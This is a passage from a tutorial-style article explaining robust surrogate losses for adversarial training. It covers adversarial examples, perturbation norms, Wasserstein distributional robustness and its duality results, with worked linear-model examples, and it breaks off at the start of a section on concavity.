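# Robust surrogate losses: provable protection against adversarial examples at moderate cost

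## Adversarial examples and what it means to guarantee robustness

A robust surrogate loss is a training objective that makes a machine-learning classifier harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to its input. It measures the loss on the worst altered version of each training example, minus a penalty that grows with the size of the change, whereas ordinary training uses the unaltered example. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) proposed it as an alternative to two existing approaches. Training a network on examples found by attack algorithms is fast, but gives no guarantee against untried attacks. Formal verification does prove robustness, but requires a prohibitive amount of computation even for small networks. With the surrogate, if the loss is smooth enough and the penalty large enough, the worst altered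 input is easy to find, and the result gives a proven upper bound on the average loss under small shifts of the data. Training took five to ten times as long as ordinary training.

### Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input $x$, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and assigns it to one of several classes. A neural network does this in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a simple non-linear function to the result, and the last layer produces one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable weights.

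A loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ is a number that measures how badly the network does on an input $x$ whose correct class is $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Ordinary training, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over $n$ training examples:

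$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

The standard training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, draws a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), moves the weights a short step the opposite way, and repeats this many thousands of times. One can compute the gradient with respect to the input in the same way. Mądry and Kolter, in the conference tutorial slides *Adversarial Robustness*, trace adversarial examples to this, because an attacker can use gradients to find a bad change to the image just as the person training the network uses them to find good weights.

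An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, who constructed one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. The best-known case is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. They shifted the pixel values of a photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The image network GoogLeNet had classified the original as "panda" with 57.7% confidence, but it classified the changed version as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. To a person the two pictures look the same. The change left at most 0.7% of the probability for "panda", so the cross-entropy loss rose from 0.55 to at least 4.96.

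Random noise harms classifiers far less than adversarial changes do. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits, the digits became hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. A network can therefore pass any number of tests with typical disturbances and still be vulnerable to the worst one. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) still reports that such perturbations can be found for a great many trained networks, in audio as well as in images.

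### The size of a perturbation and the worst-case loss

A norm makes "slightly" precise by assigning a size to the change $\delta$, a vector that turns the input $x$ into $x + \delta$. Two norms are the most common in this literature. The Euclidean norm $\|\delta\|_2$ is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The maximum norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of any entry. For $\delta = (-0.3, -0.4)$, the Euclidean norm is $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$ and the maximum norm is 0.4.

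The maximum and Euclidean norms of a perturbation differ little in two dimensions but can differ greatly in images. A handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset has 784 pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.25 gives a perturbation with a maximum norm of 0.25 and a Euclidean norm of $0.25 \times \sqrt{784} = 7$, so a robustness figure means little unless the norm is stated.

The perturbation set is the collection of all $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$, for a chosen norm and limit $\varepsilon$. For inputs of two numbers, this is a disc under the Euclidean norm and a square under the maximum norm. People really care about the set of all images that look much the same to a human, but nobody has a good mathematical description of that set, so these simpler sets stand in for it. Mądry and Kolter point out that rotating and shifting a picture is enough to fool state-of-the-art vision models,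 and a small rotation can alter many pixels by a lot.

Given a perturbation set, the worst-case loss on one example is

$$\ell^{\max}(\theta; x, y) \;=\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \ell(\theta; x + \delta, y).$$

This search over $\delta$, with the network held fixed, is the inner maximisation. Robust training puts it inside the usual minimisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \; \ell(\theta; x_i + \delta_i, y_i).$$

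Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the adversary acts after the weights are set, knows them exactly, and may choose a separate $\delta_i$ for each example. A defence that works in this setting does not depend on keeping the network secret.

In principle, gradient descent still applies. Danskin's theorem allows one to find the maximising $\delta$, compute the ordinary gradient at the altered input, and step as usual. But *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of Kolter and Mądry's online course notes, points out that the theorem strictly holds only for an exact maximum. With an approximate one, very little follows formally about the step, although in practice solving the inner maximisation more accurately gives a better result.

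### Lower bounds, upper bounds and the gap between them

Suppose an attack algorithm searches the perturbation set and returns some $\delta$. The loss at that point cannot exceed the maximum over the whole set. Every attack, however crude or clever, therefore yields a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A certificate works from the other side: it is a computed number that provably lies at or above the loss for every $\delta$ in the set, including all those that nobody has examined. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, writes the two side by side, and together they say

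$$\text{loss at the attack's } \delta \;\;\le\;\; \ell^{\max} \;\;\le\;\; \text{certificate}.$$

A low certificate guarantees a low worst-case loss, but a low loss under attack may mean either that the network is robust or that the search missed the dangerous point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists too weak an attack, a badly conditioned search, and misleading gradients as ordinary reasons for a miss. In one demonstration in *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a 20-step gradient search made a specially trained digit classifier err on 2.83% of test images, and a 40-step search on 2.86%. That agreement is encouraging, but the true worst-case error could still be 20%.

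A certificate is a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss, but it can be so loose that it proves nothing about a robust network. With cross-entropy, a loss below $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ means that the correct class has more than half the probability, so the prediction is right. A certificate below this threshold therefore guarantees that no perturbation in the set can cause an error. If the certificate is higher, the question stays open until someone finds a successful attack or a tighter bound.

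The same distinction applies to training. Brau and colleagues observe that training on the output of attacks minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The worst-case loss itself can still be high, because only an upper bound limits it.

### A linear classifier, where the answer is exact

For one simple model the floor and the ceiling meet. Take two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a linear classifier that computes the score $w^\top x + b$ and predicts its sign. The two-class form of cross-entropy is the logistic loss,

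$$\ell = \ln\!\left(1 + e^{-m}\right), \qquad m = y\,(w^\top x + b),$$

where the margin $m$ is positive when the prediction is right, and the loss falls as $m$ grows.

A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $y\,w^\top\delta$ and does nothing else. Because the loss only ever falls with the margin, the adversary's best move is to make $y\,w^\top\delta$ as negative as possible. Under a Euclidean limit, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that $|w^\top \delta| \le \|w\|_2\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon\|w\|_2$, and the perturbation $\delta^\star = -y\,\varepsilon\, w/\|w\|_2$, which pushes straight against the weight vector, reaches that limit. Hence

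$$\ell^{\max} = \ln\!\left(1 + e^{-m + \varepsilon\|w\|_2}\right).$$

Let $w = (3, 4)$, $b = 0$, $x = (0.6, 0.3)$, $y = +1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The margin is $1.8 + 1.2 = 3$ and the ordinary loss is 0.049. The weight vector has length 5, so the worst perturbation, the vector $(-0.3, -0.4)$ from above, reduces the margin by $0.5 \times 5 = 2.5$. The margin drops to 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.474, which is still below the threshold of 0.693. Since $3/5 = 0.6$, the prediction stays correct under every perturbation shorter than 0.6.

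Suppose we did not know the formula for the worst-case loss. A weak attack that changes only the first number, with $\delta = (-0.5, 0)$, reduces the margin to 1.5 and gives a loss of 0.201. A loose certificate encloses the disc of allowed perturbations in a square, which is easier to handle, and computes the worst case there. Each coordinate can then move by 0.5, so the margin can fall by $0.5 \times (3 + 4) = 3.5$, and the bound is 0.974. The true worst-case loss, 0.474, lies between the two values. The attack makes the classifier look safer than it is, and the certificate is valid but fails to prove robustness that the classifier has.

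The certifier's square is the perturbation set of the maximum norm, and the same argument is exact for that norm if we replace $\|w\|_2$ with $\|w\|_1$, the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues used this case to explain adversarial examples. If a classifier has $n$ inputs and its weights have average size $a$, changing every input by $\varepsilon$ can move the score by $\varepsilon a n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though the change to each input stays the same size. With 784 pixels, $a = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the score can move by almost 20. For a logistic classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, their worst-case perturbation at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised the error to 99%, which is the exact worst-case error for this model and perturbation set.

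Robust training is easy here too. A formula replaces the inner maximum, leaving a convex problem in $w$, so descent can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) use this fact to build fast solvers in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*.

### Why deep networks have no such formula

The derivation relied on the score being linear in $\delta$, so the most damaging direction was the same everywhere and could be found directly from the weights. In a deep network, units switch on and off as the input changes, so the most damaging direction at $x$ may be harmless a short distance away. Maurya, Barik and Honorio (2022), in *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, give the worst perturbation for the logistic loss in closed form under any norm, but even for a two-layer network they need an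 iterative procedure. For networks built from the common ReLU unit, $\max(0, z)$, exact verification is NP-complete, as De Palma notes, and the known exact methods can take time exponential in the size of the network.

The remaining option is search, and the basic method is gradient ascent, which starts at some point, then repeatedly computes the slope and steps uphill. For example, $f(z) = -(z-2)^2$ peaks at $z = 2$. At $z = 0$ the slope is 4, so with a step size of 0.25 the search moves to 1, then to 1.5 and 1.75. The error halves with each step and is 0.002 after ten steps.

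Gradient ascent works so well here because the function is concave, meaning that the straight line between any two points of its graph never rises above the graph. An example is $f(z) = -z^2$. Any local maximum of a concave function is also its global maximum. This parabola is also strongly concave: it curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, which rules out long flat stretches where ascent would be slow. Gradient ascent can fail on a function that curves upwards, such as $z^2$ on the interval from $-1$ to 2. If it starts at $-0.5$, it moves left and stops at the boundary with a value of 1, so it never reaches the value 4 at the other end. Attacks on deep networks can get stuck at a local maximum in the same way, but in thousands of dimensions, which is why they give only lower bounds on the maximum.

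Smoothness is a separate property. A function is smooth if its slope changes at a bounded rate, meaning that the slopes at $z$ and $z'$ differ by at most $L\,|z - z'|$ for some fixed number $L$. The logistic loss $\ln(1 + e^{-z})$ is smooth with $L = 1/4$. The ReLU is not smooth for any $L$, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Smoothness alone does not make maximisation easy, because a smooth function can curve upwards and have many peaks. But it limits how sharply the function can curve upwards, and Sinha and colleagues use that limit by subtracting a penalty that curves upwards more sharply.

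### What to ask of any method

Verification typically proves that one prediction stays the same throughout the perturbation set. Brau and colleagues stress that such a proof concerns stability and not correctness, since a confidently wrong prediction at $x$ can still be provably robust. The field therefore reports certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which robustness is proven at a stated distance. The robust surrogate instead provides a bound on average loss, which guarantees less about any single input.

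The perturbations a robustness guarantee covers depend on the norm, the size limit, and how that limit is applied. It can apply to each input separately or to the average perturbation over the whole data distribution (a limit on the Wasserstein distance). Under an average limit, an adversary may leave most inputs alone and change a few of them a great deal.

The added training time is the easiest drawback of robustness guarantees to measure. Some methods also need heavy computation for each prediction they certify, and some are less accurate on unperturbed inputs. De Palma reports that, even with the best methods of early 2026, making a network verifiable still significantly reduces its ordinary performance.

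## The robust surrogate loss: a price on perturbation instead of a limit

Under a fixed limit $\varepsilon$, the adversary can move an input anywhere within that distance without penalty, but no further. The robust surrogate loss replaces the limit with a penalty that grows with distance. The adversary can make any change, but the penalty is subtracted from the resulting loss, so only changes that raise the loss a lot for their size benefit the adversary.

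### Loss minus price

Let $z_0 = (x_0, y_0)$ be a training example, an input with its label, and let $z = (x, y)$ be an altered version of it. Sinha and colleagues define the robust surrogate loss as

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0) \;=\; \sup_{z}\,\bigl\{\, \ell(\theta; z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_0) \,\bigr\}.$$

Here $\ell(\theta; z)$ is the ordinary loss on the altered example. The transport cost $c(z, z_0)$ measures the size of the change. It is never negative, is zero when $z = z_0$, and usually equals the squared Euclidean distance $\|x - x_0\|_2^2$. The parameter $\gamma \ge 0$ is the penalty per unit of transport cost. The supremum, $\sup$, is the smallest number that the expression in braces never exceeds. It equals the maximum if there is one, and infinity if the expression has no upper bound.

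Suppose an image has a loss of 0.2, and the adversary can raise it to 1.5 by moving the image a distance of 0.5, or to 3 by moving it a distance of 1. The transport costs are 0.25 and 1. At $\gamma = 1$ the long move is better, because $3 - 1 = 2$ is more than $1.5 - 0.25 = 1.25$. At $\gamma = 4$ the short move is better and gives $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$. At $\gamma = 10$ both moves give less than 0.2, so the surrogate is the ordinary loss of 0.2.

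The surrogate is never below the ordinary loss, since the adversary can always leave the example unchanged and incur no penalty. Raising $\gamma$ never increases the surrogate. At $\gamma = 0$ it equals the highest loss anywhere in the input space, and for a smooth loss it approaches the ordinary loss as $\gamma$ grows. Unlike a larger $\varepsilon$, a larger $\gamma$ therefore means a weaker adversary.

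As it stands, the definition would let the adversary change the label too. Calling a clear picture of a 3 an 8 would produce a huge loss without fooling anyone. Sinha and colleagues rule this out with the cost

$$c(z, z_0) = \|x - x_0\|_2^2 + \infty \cdot \mathbf{1}\{y \neq y_0\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y \neq y_0\}$ is 1 if the label has changed and 0 otherwise, and $\infty \cdot 0$ counts as 0. A new label costs infinitely much, so the supremum runs over inputs only:

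$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; (x_0, y_0)) = \sup_{x}\,\bigl\{\, \ell(\theta; (x, y_0)) - \gamma \|x - x_0\|_2^2 \,\bigr\}.$$

The same trick can confine an attack to part of an image, such as the area a sticker might cover, by putting an infinite penalty on changes to any pixel outside that part.

How far the input moves depends on the example. At the best altered input $x^\star$, the loss gained by one more small step equals the price of that step. For the squared Euclidean cost, this means

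$$x^\star - x_0 = \frac{1}{2\gamma}\,\nabla_x \ell(\theta; (x^\star, y_0)),$$

so the perturbation is the gradient of the loss at the destination, divided by $2\gamma$. Inputs move far where the loss is steep and hardly at all where it is flat. There is also a limit of sorts, because the adversary never pays more than it can gain. If the loss always lies between 0 and 5, and $\gamma = 20$, then the transport cost is at most $5/20 = 0.25$ and no input moves further than 0.5.

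### Linear regression, where the surrogate has a formula

Linear regression predicts a number $y$ from an input $x$ by computing $\theta^\top x$, and its usual loss is the squared error $(y - \theta^\top x)^2$. Let $r = y - \theta^\top x_0$ be the residual, the error on the unaltered input. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the residual to $r - \theta^\top \delta$. As with the linear classifier, the most efficient direction is along the weight vector, and a step of length $t$ in that direction raises the size of the residual from $|r|$ to $|r| + t\|\theta\|$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is the Euclidean norm. The adversary therefore maximises

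$$\bigl(|r| + t\|\theta\|\bigr)^2 - \gamma t^2$$

over $t \ge 0$. The coefficient of $t^2$ is $\|\theta\|^2 - \gamma$. If $\gamma > \|\theta\|^2$, the expression is a parabola that opens downwards, and setting its slope to zero gives

$$t^\star = \frac{\|\theta\|\,|r|}{\gamma - \|\theta\|^2}, \qquad \phi_\gamma = \frac{\gamma\, r^2}{\gamma - \|\theta\|^2}.$$

If $\gamma < \|\theta\|^2$, the parabola opens upwards. Every further step then adds more loss than it costs, and the surrogate is infinite.

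When $\|\theta\| = 1$, $r = 1$ and $\gamma = 4$, the input moves by $1/3$, so the residual grows to $4/3$ and the loss rises from 1 to $16/9$. Subtracting the penalty of $4 \times (1/3)^2 = 4/9$ leaves a surrogate loss of $4/3$. Other values of $\gamma$ give the following results for the same model and example.

| Penalty $\gamma$ | Distance moved | Loss after the move | Price paid | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
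| 101 | 0.01 | 1.020 | 0.010 | 1.01 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 1.778 | 0.444 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 121 | 110 | 11 |
| 1 or less | no best distance | unbounded | unbounded | infinite |

The surrogate is close to the ordinary loss over most of the range of $\gamma$, but grows without bound as $\gamma$ approaches $\|\theta\|^2$. Deep networks have a similar threshold, which depends on how sharply the loss can curve upwards.

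A fixed limit and a penalty distribute perturbation differently across examples. Consider two examples with residuals 1.4 and 0.2, again with $\|\theta\| = 1$. Under a limit of $1/3$, both inputs move by $1/3$. Under a penalty of 4, the distance is proportional to the residual, so the inputs move by 0.467 and 0.067. An example that the model fits perfectly would not move under the penalty, because the penalty for moving it would exceed the increase in loss. Under the limit, its loss would rise from 0 to $1/9$.

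The formula multiplies every squared residual by the same factor, $\gamma/(\gamma - \|\theta\|^2)$, so training on the surrogate minimizes the ordinary mean squared error times a number that increases with the length of the weight vector. At $\gamma = 4$ the factor is $4/3$ for $\|\theta\|^2 = 1$ and 2 for $\|\theta\|^2 = 2$, so the model with the longer weight vector needs a mean squared error a third lower to reach the same average surrogate loss.

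### The distance between two distributions

The surrogate charges for changes to one example at a time, but its guarantee concerns the whole data distribution. To connect the two, we need a measure of how far a distribution has shifted. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of methods that optimise for the worst plausible distribution, compare two distributions to two piles of sand. A transport plan lists how much sand goes from each place in the old pile to each place in the new one. The Wasserstein distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan that turns one pile into the other:

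$$W_c(P, Q) = \inf_{\pi \in \Pi(P,Q)} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[c(Z, Z_0)\bigr].$$

Here $Q$ is the original distribution, $P$ is the new one, $\Pi(P,Q)$ is the set of all plans that turn $Q$ into $P$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the probability mass that the plan $\pi$ moves from $Z_0$ to $Z$.

Suppose $Q$ has half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and $P$ has half at 1 and half at 2. One plan shifts all the mass by 1, for an average squared distance of 1. Another leaves the mass at 1 where it is and moves the other half from 0 to 2, for an average squared distance of $\tfrac12 \times 2^2 = 2$. With squared distance as the cost, $W_c(P,Q)$ is therefore 1. The two plans would be tied under plain distance, but squaring favours many short moves over a few long ones.

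The Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ around $Q$ contains every distribution $P$ with $W_c(P, Q) \le \rho$. With the squared cost, $\rho$ is in squared units. Many authors take the square root of $W_c$ to get an ordinary distance, so a ball with $\rho = 0.01$ in this notation has a radius of 0.1 in theirs.

A common alternative, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same outcomes, which makes it poorly suited to adversarial examples. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) point out in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* that a Kullback–Leibler ball around a finite training set cannot contain any distribution with a continuous density. A Wasserstein ball can contain distributions on new inputs, including slightly altered training images.

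### From whole distributions back to single examples

The worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball seems impossible to find, since the search runs over infinitely many distributions on a space with hundreds of dimensions. Duality, a standard technique that exchanges a constraint for a price, reduces it to separate searches around single examples. Sinha and colleagues state two results. If the adversary pays a fixed price $\gamma$ for shifting the distribution, then

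$$\sup_{P}\,\bigl\{\, \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)] - \gamma W_c(P, Q) \,\bigr\} = \mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma(\theta; Z)].$$

If the adversary instead has a fixed budget $\rho > 0$, then

$$\sup_{P:\, W_c(P,Q) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)] = \inf_{\gamma \ge 0}\,\bigl\{\, \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma(\theta; Z)] \,\bigr\}.$$

The optimal value of the fixed-price problem thus equals the average surrogate. The worst average loss in the ball equals the minimum over $\gamma$ of the average surrogate plus $\gamma\rho$.

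The proof for a fixed $\gamma$ is short. Under any plan, mass that the adversary moves from $z_0$ to $z$ contributes $\ell(\theta; z) - \gamma c(z, z_0)$, which is by definition at most $\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0)$. So no plan can achieve more than the average surrogate. The adversary can reach this bound, or come as close as desired, by sending each example to its own best destination.

One half of the budget result follows directly. If $P$ lies in the ball, then $\rho - W_c(P,Q)$ is not negative, so adding $\gamma$ times this number cannot lower the total:

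$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + \gamma\bigl(\rho - W_c(P,Q)\bigr) \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma].$$

This argument gives a valid upper bound for every $\gamma \ge 0$, provided that one can compute the surrogate. It does not use smoothness or concavity.

It is harder to show that the best $\gamma$ leaves no gap. Sinha and colleagues use the fact that the problem is convex when the unknown is a distribution. The average loss is linear in $P$, so a half-and-half mixture of two distributions has the average of their two losses. The Wasserstein distance is convex in $P$, because the adversary can reach the mixture by following each of the two transport plans with half the mass, at the average of their costs. Leaving the data unchanged has zero transport cost, which is strictly below the budget. Under these conditions, classical duality theory guarantees that the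 two sides are equal. The equality holds however many peaks the loss has as a function of the image, but the peaks make $\phi_\gamma$ difficult to compute for each example.

Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, prove the budget result under weaker conditions and describe the worst distribution, if one exists. This distribution sends mass only to points that maximise loss minus price at the best value of $\gamma$. If that $\gamma$ is above zero, the distribution uses the whole budget. If $\gamma$ is zero, the budget is large enough to move all the mass to where the loss is highest.

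They also emphasise a practical advantage: the right-hand side involves only the original distribution, from which we have samples, and a minimisation over the single number $\gamma$. We never have to compute the Wasserstein distance between two given distributions. Kuhn and colleagues report that computing this distance with squared Euclidean cost is intractable in general, even when one distribution is continuous and the other has only two points.

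### The regression example again

Linear regression lets us check the budget result from both sides. Let $M$ be the mean squared error on the unaltered data and keep $\|\theta\| = 1$. The average surrogate is $\gamma M/(\gamma - 1)$, so we need the smallest value of

$$\gamma\rho + \frac{\gamma M}{\gamma - 1}, \qquad \gamma > 1.$$

The slope is zero at $\gamma = 1 + \sqrt{M/\rho}$, and substituting this value gives

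$$\rho + 2\sqrt{M\rho} + M = \bigl(\sqrt{M} + \sqrt{\rho}\bigr)^2.$$

The same answer follows without duality if we consider the adversary's choices directly. If example $i$ moves a distance $t_i$, the absolute value of its residual grows to at most $|r_i| + t_i$. The residuals have a root mean square of $\sqrt M$, and the budget limits the root mean square of the distances to $\sqrt\rho$. By the triangle inequality, the root mean square of the sums is at most $\sqrt M + \sqrt\rho$, and the adversary reaches this bound by making each distance proportional to $|r_i|$. The worst-case mean squared residual is therefore $(\sqrt M + \sqrt\rho)^2$, which matches the result from duality.

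With $M = 1$ and $\rho = 1/9$, the best penalty is $\gamma = 4$ and the worst-case loss is $(1 + 1/3)^2 = 16/9$. This is the average surrogate of $4/3$ plus $\gamma\rho = 4/9$. Other penalties give looser bounds, such as 2.22 at $\gamma = 2$ and 2.32 at $\gamma = 11$.

Sinha and colleagues choose $\gamma$ before training instead of searching for the best penalty during it. They accept whatever radius results, which is the average transport cost of the adversary's moves. In the regression example with $\gamma = 4$, this radius is $M/9$, so it shrinks from 0.111 to 0.028 as training reduces the mean squared error $M$ from 1 to 0.25. The amount of robustness can therefore change during training even though $\gamma$ is fixed.

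### What an average budget allows

The budget $\rho$ applies to the average over the data, so the adversary can divide it among the examples however it likes. Suppose there are 100 images, $\rho = 0.01$, and the cost is squared distance. The adversary may move every image by 0.1, since each move costs 0.01. It may also move 25 images by 0.2, or move one image by 1, and leave the rest unchanged. All three plans have an average cost of 0.01.

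A distribution can even split a single example. For instance, the adversary could move one hundredth of an image's mass by 10. Whether this helps the adversary depends on the shape of the loss. If the loss minus the penalty for perturbation has a single peak around each example, as in the regression case, all of an example's mass goes to the same place.

Concentrating the budget sometimes reveals a fragile model. Lee and Raginsky (2017), in *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances*, give an example with data spread evenly between 0 and 1. One model has a loss of 1 everywhere. The other has a loss of 0 below 1 and a very large loss from 1 to 2. Ordinary training always picks the second model because its loss on the data is zero, although a small shift in the data could make its loss very large. Suppose there are 100 data points, the largest is at 0.9, and the large loss is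 1,000. If only this point moves to 1, the average squared distance moved is $0.1^2/100 = 0.0001$, and the average loss rises from 0 to 10. A budget of 0.0001 is therefore enough to make robust training prefer the first model.

Because an average budget includes every plan that stays within a limit on each example, it also covers the adversary of adversarial training. If each input may move by at most $\sqrt\rho$, the average squared distance is at most $\rho$, so Sinha and colleagues obtain the chain

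$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \sqrt\rho} \ell(\theta; x_i + \delta_i, y_i) \;\le\; \sup_{P:\, W_c(P, \widehat P_n) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_\gamma(\theta; z_i),$$

where $\widehat P_n$ is the distribution that gives each of the $n$ examples the same weight. The two residuals of 1.4 and 0.2 have a mean square of exactly 1. If each input may move by $1/3$, the average loss can reach 1.644. If the inputs share an average budget of $1/9$, it can reach 1.778. The bound on the right also equals 1.778 at $\gamma = 4$.

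Covering more attacks raises the bound. A certificate for an average perturbation budget may look bad because of a few large perturbations that no attacker with a strict limit on each example could make.

### A limit on each example as a special case

A single family of Wasserstein distances contains both kinds of constraint. The distance of order $p$ averages the $p$-th power of the distance moved and then takes the $p$-th root:

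$$W_p(P, Q) = \inf_{\pi \in \Pi(P,Q)} \bigl(\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\|Z - Z_0\|^p\bigr]\bigr)^{1/p}.$$

Order 2 is the square root of the squared-distance version above. As $p$ grows, long moves count for more. Moving all 100 images by 0.1 gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 at every order. Moving one image by 1 gives $0.01^{1/p}$, which is 0.01 at order 1, 0.1 at order 2, and 0.63 at order 10. In the limit of infinite order it gives 1, because only the longest move counts, no matter how little mass moves that far.

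A ball of infinite order with radius $\varepsilon$ therefore contains exactly the distributions the adversary can reach by moving every example by at most $\varepsilon$. The worst average loss in this ball is the average of the examples' individual worst-case losses, which is the objective of adversarial training. Kuhn and colleagues describe strong connections between the infinite-order case and adversarial machine learning, but warn that this case needs separate treatment because the objective is no longer linear in the transport plan.

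The order can greatly affect the worst-case loss. For the earlier linear classifier with weights $(3, 4)$ and a single data point with margin 3, a radius of 0.5 at infinite order means that no bit of mass can move more than 0.5, and the worst-case loss is 0.474, as calculated earlier. At order 2, the same radius gives a loss of about 0.58, because the adversary moves roughly a fifth of the mass by 1.12, past the decision boundary, and the rest by less than 0.1.

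At order 1 the worst-case loss jumps to 2.55. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the worst case for logistic regression at this order is exactly the ordinary loss plus the radius times the steepest slope of the loss, which here is $0.049 + 0.5 \times 5$. The adversary gets close to this value by moving a tiny fraction of the mass very far. Moving one percent of the mass by 50 already brings the loss to 2.52.

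For squared error at order 1, the worst-case loss is infinite. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show this with data that all lie at 0 and a loss of $\xi^2$ at each point $\xi$. If the average distance moved can be at most $b$, the adversary can move a fraction $b/D$ of the mass to a point at distance $D$. The average loss is then $(b/D) \times D^2 = bD$, which grows without bound as $D$ increases. Blanchet and Murthy give the general rule that the worst case is infinite when the loss grows faster than the transport cost. This is one reason to penalize squared distance instead of plain distance.

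A fixed limit is equivalent to a transport cost that is zero up to the distance $\varepsilon$ and infinite beyond it. The surrogate then equals the worst-case loss $\ell^{\max}$ for any positive $\gamma$. But this cost is constant within the limit, so unlike the squared distance, it doesn't help remove the peaks of the loss there.

### Where the idea came from

The mathematics comes from decision-making under uncertainty. Kuhn and colleagues trace the worst-distribution approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Pflug and Wozabal introduced balls based on transport cost in 2007, for choosing investment portfolios. At first, solving the resulting problems for continuous data required global optimisation, which was slow and could miss the true worst case.

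In 2015, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn made many of these problems tractable for the distance of order 1 and losses that are the maximum of finitely many concave functions. Their proof splits the unknown distribution into one piece for each data point, introduces a penalty for transport, and replaces each piece with a single point that maximizes the loss minus the penalty. The surrogate is built on this same expression. For their class of losses, the calculation becomes a convex problem of finite size.

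In that work, the radius was meant to cover sampling error, so the ball had to be large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. With $m > 2$ input variables and $n$ data points, their formula for a small radius shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/m}$. Halving the radius therefore takes $2^m$ times as much data, or about a thousand times as much for ten variables. They recommend choosing the radius by testing on held-out data instead. In adversarial training, the radius represents the strength of an attacker, so it need not shrink as the data grow.

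Blanchet and Murthy removed most of the restrictions in 2016. Their main application was insurance, where they wanted to bound the probability of ruin even if the model of claims was somewhat wrong. Their duality theorem covers a very broad class of losses and transport costs, as well as infinite-dimensional spaces such as the space of paths of a random process. Gao and Kleywegt independently published a very similar result a few days later.

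Lee and Raginsky brought the approach to machine learning theory in May 2017. They studied models that must work on data that has drifted from the training distribution, and they kept the radius fixed, so the price had to be optimised along with the model. They describe Sinha and colleagues' method as a relaxed version of theirs that holds the price constant to make it easier to implement. To recover the original problem, they suggest running the fixed-price method on a grid of prices. If the slope of the loss is at most $K$, the best price at order 2 lies between 0 and $K$ divided by the radius. In the classifier example above, this range is 0 to 10, and the best price is about 2.1.

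Sinha and colleagues credit the duality to Blanchet and Murthy. Earlier methods had turned the worst case over a ball into an ordinary training problem with an added regularization term, but only for a limited class of convex losses. Sinha and colleagues' contribution was to see that a fixed, high penalty on perturbation extends the approach to smooth losses that are far from convex, as in deep networks.

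The duality theory is now well established. Kuhn and colleagues cite several proofs that hold in very general spaces, and applications ranging from power systems to control engineering. For a neural network, though, applying the theorem still requires computing one supremum for every training example.

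## When the inner maximisation is easy, and when it is not

The supremum is easy to compute when the penalty curves upwards more sharply than the loss can. Sinha and colleagues build their method on this fact, which takes two short steps to prove.

### How a penalty makes a curved loss concave

Fix the weights and the label, and write $\ell(x)$ for the loss at input $x$. Suppose that the loss is smooth, so that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. Then the loss cannot rise far above its tangent plane at any point $x$:

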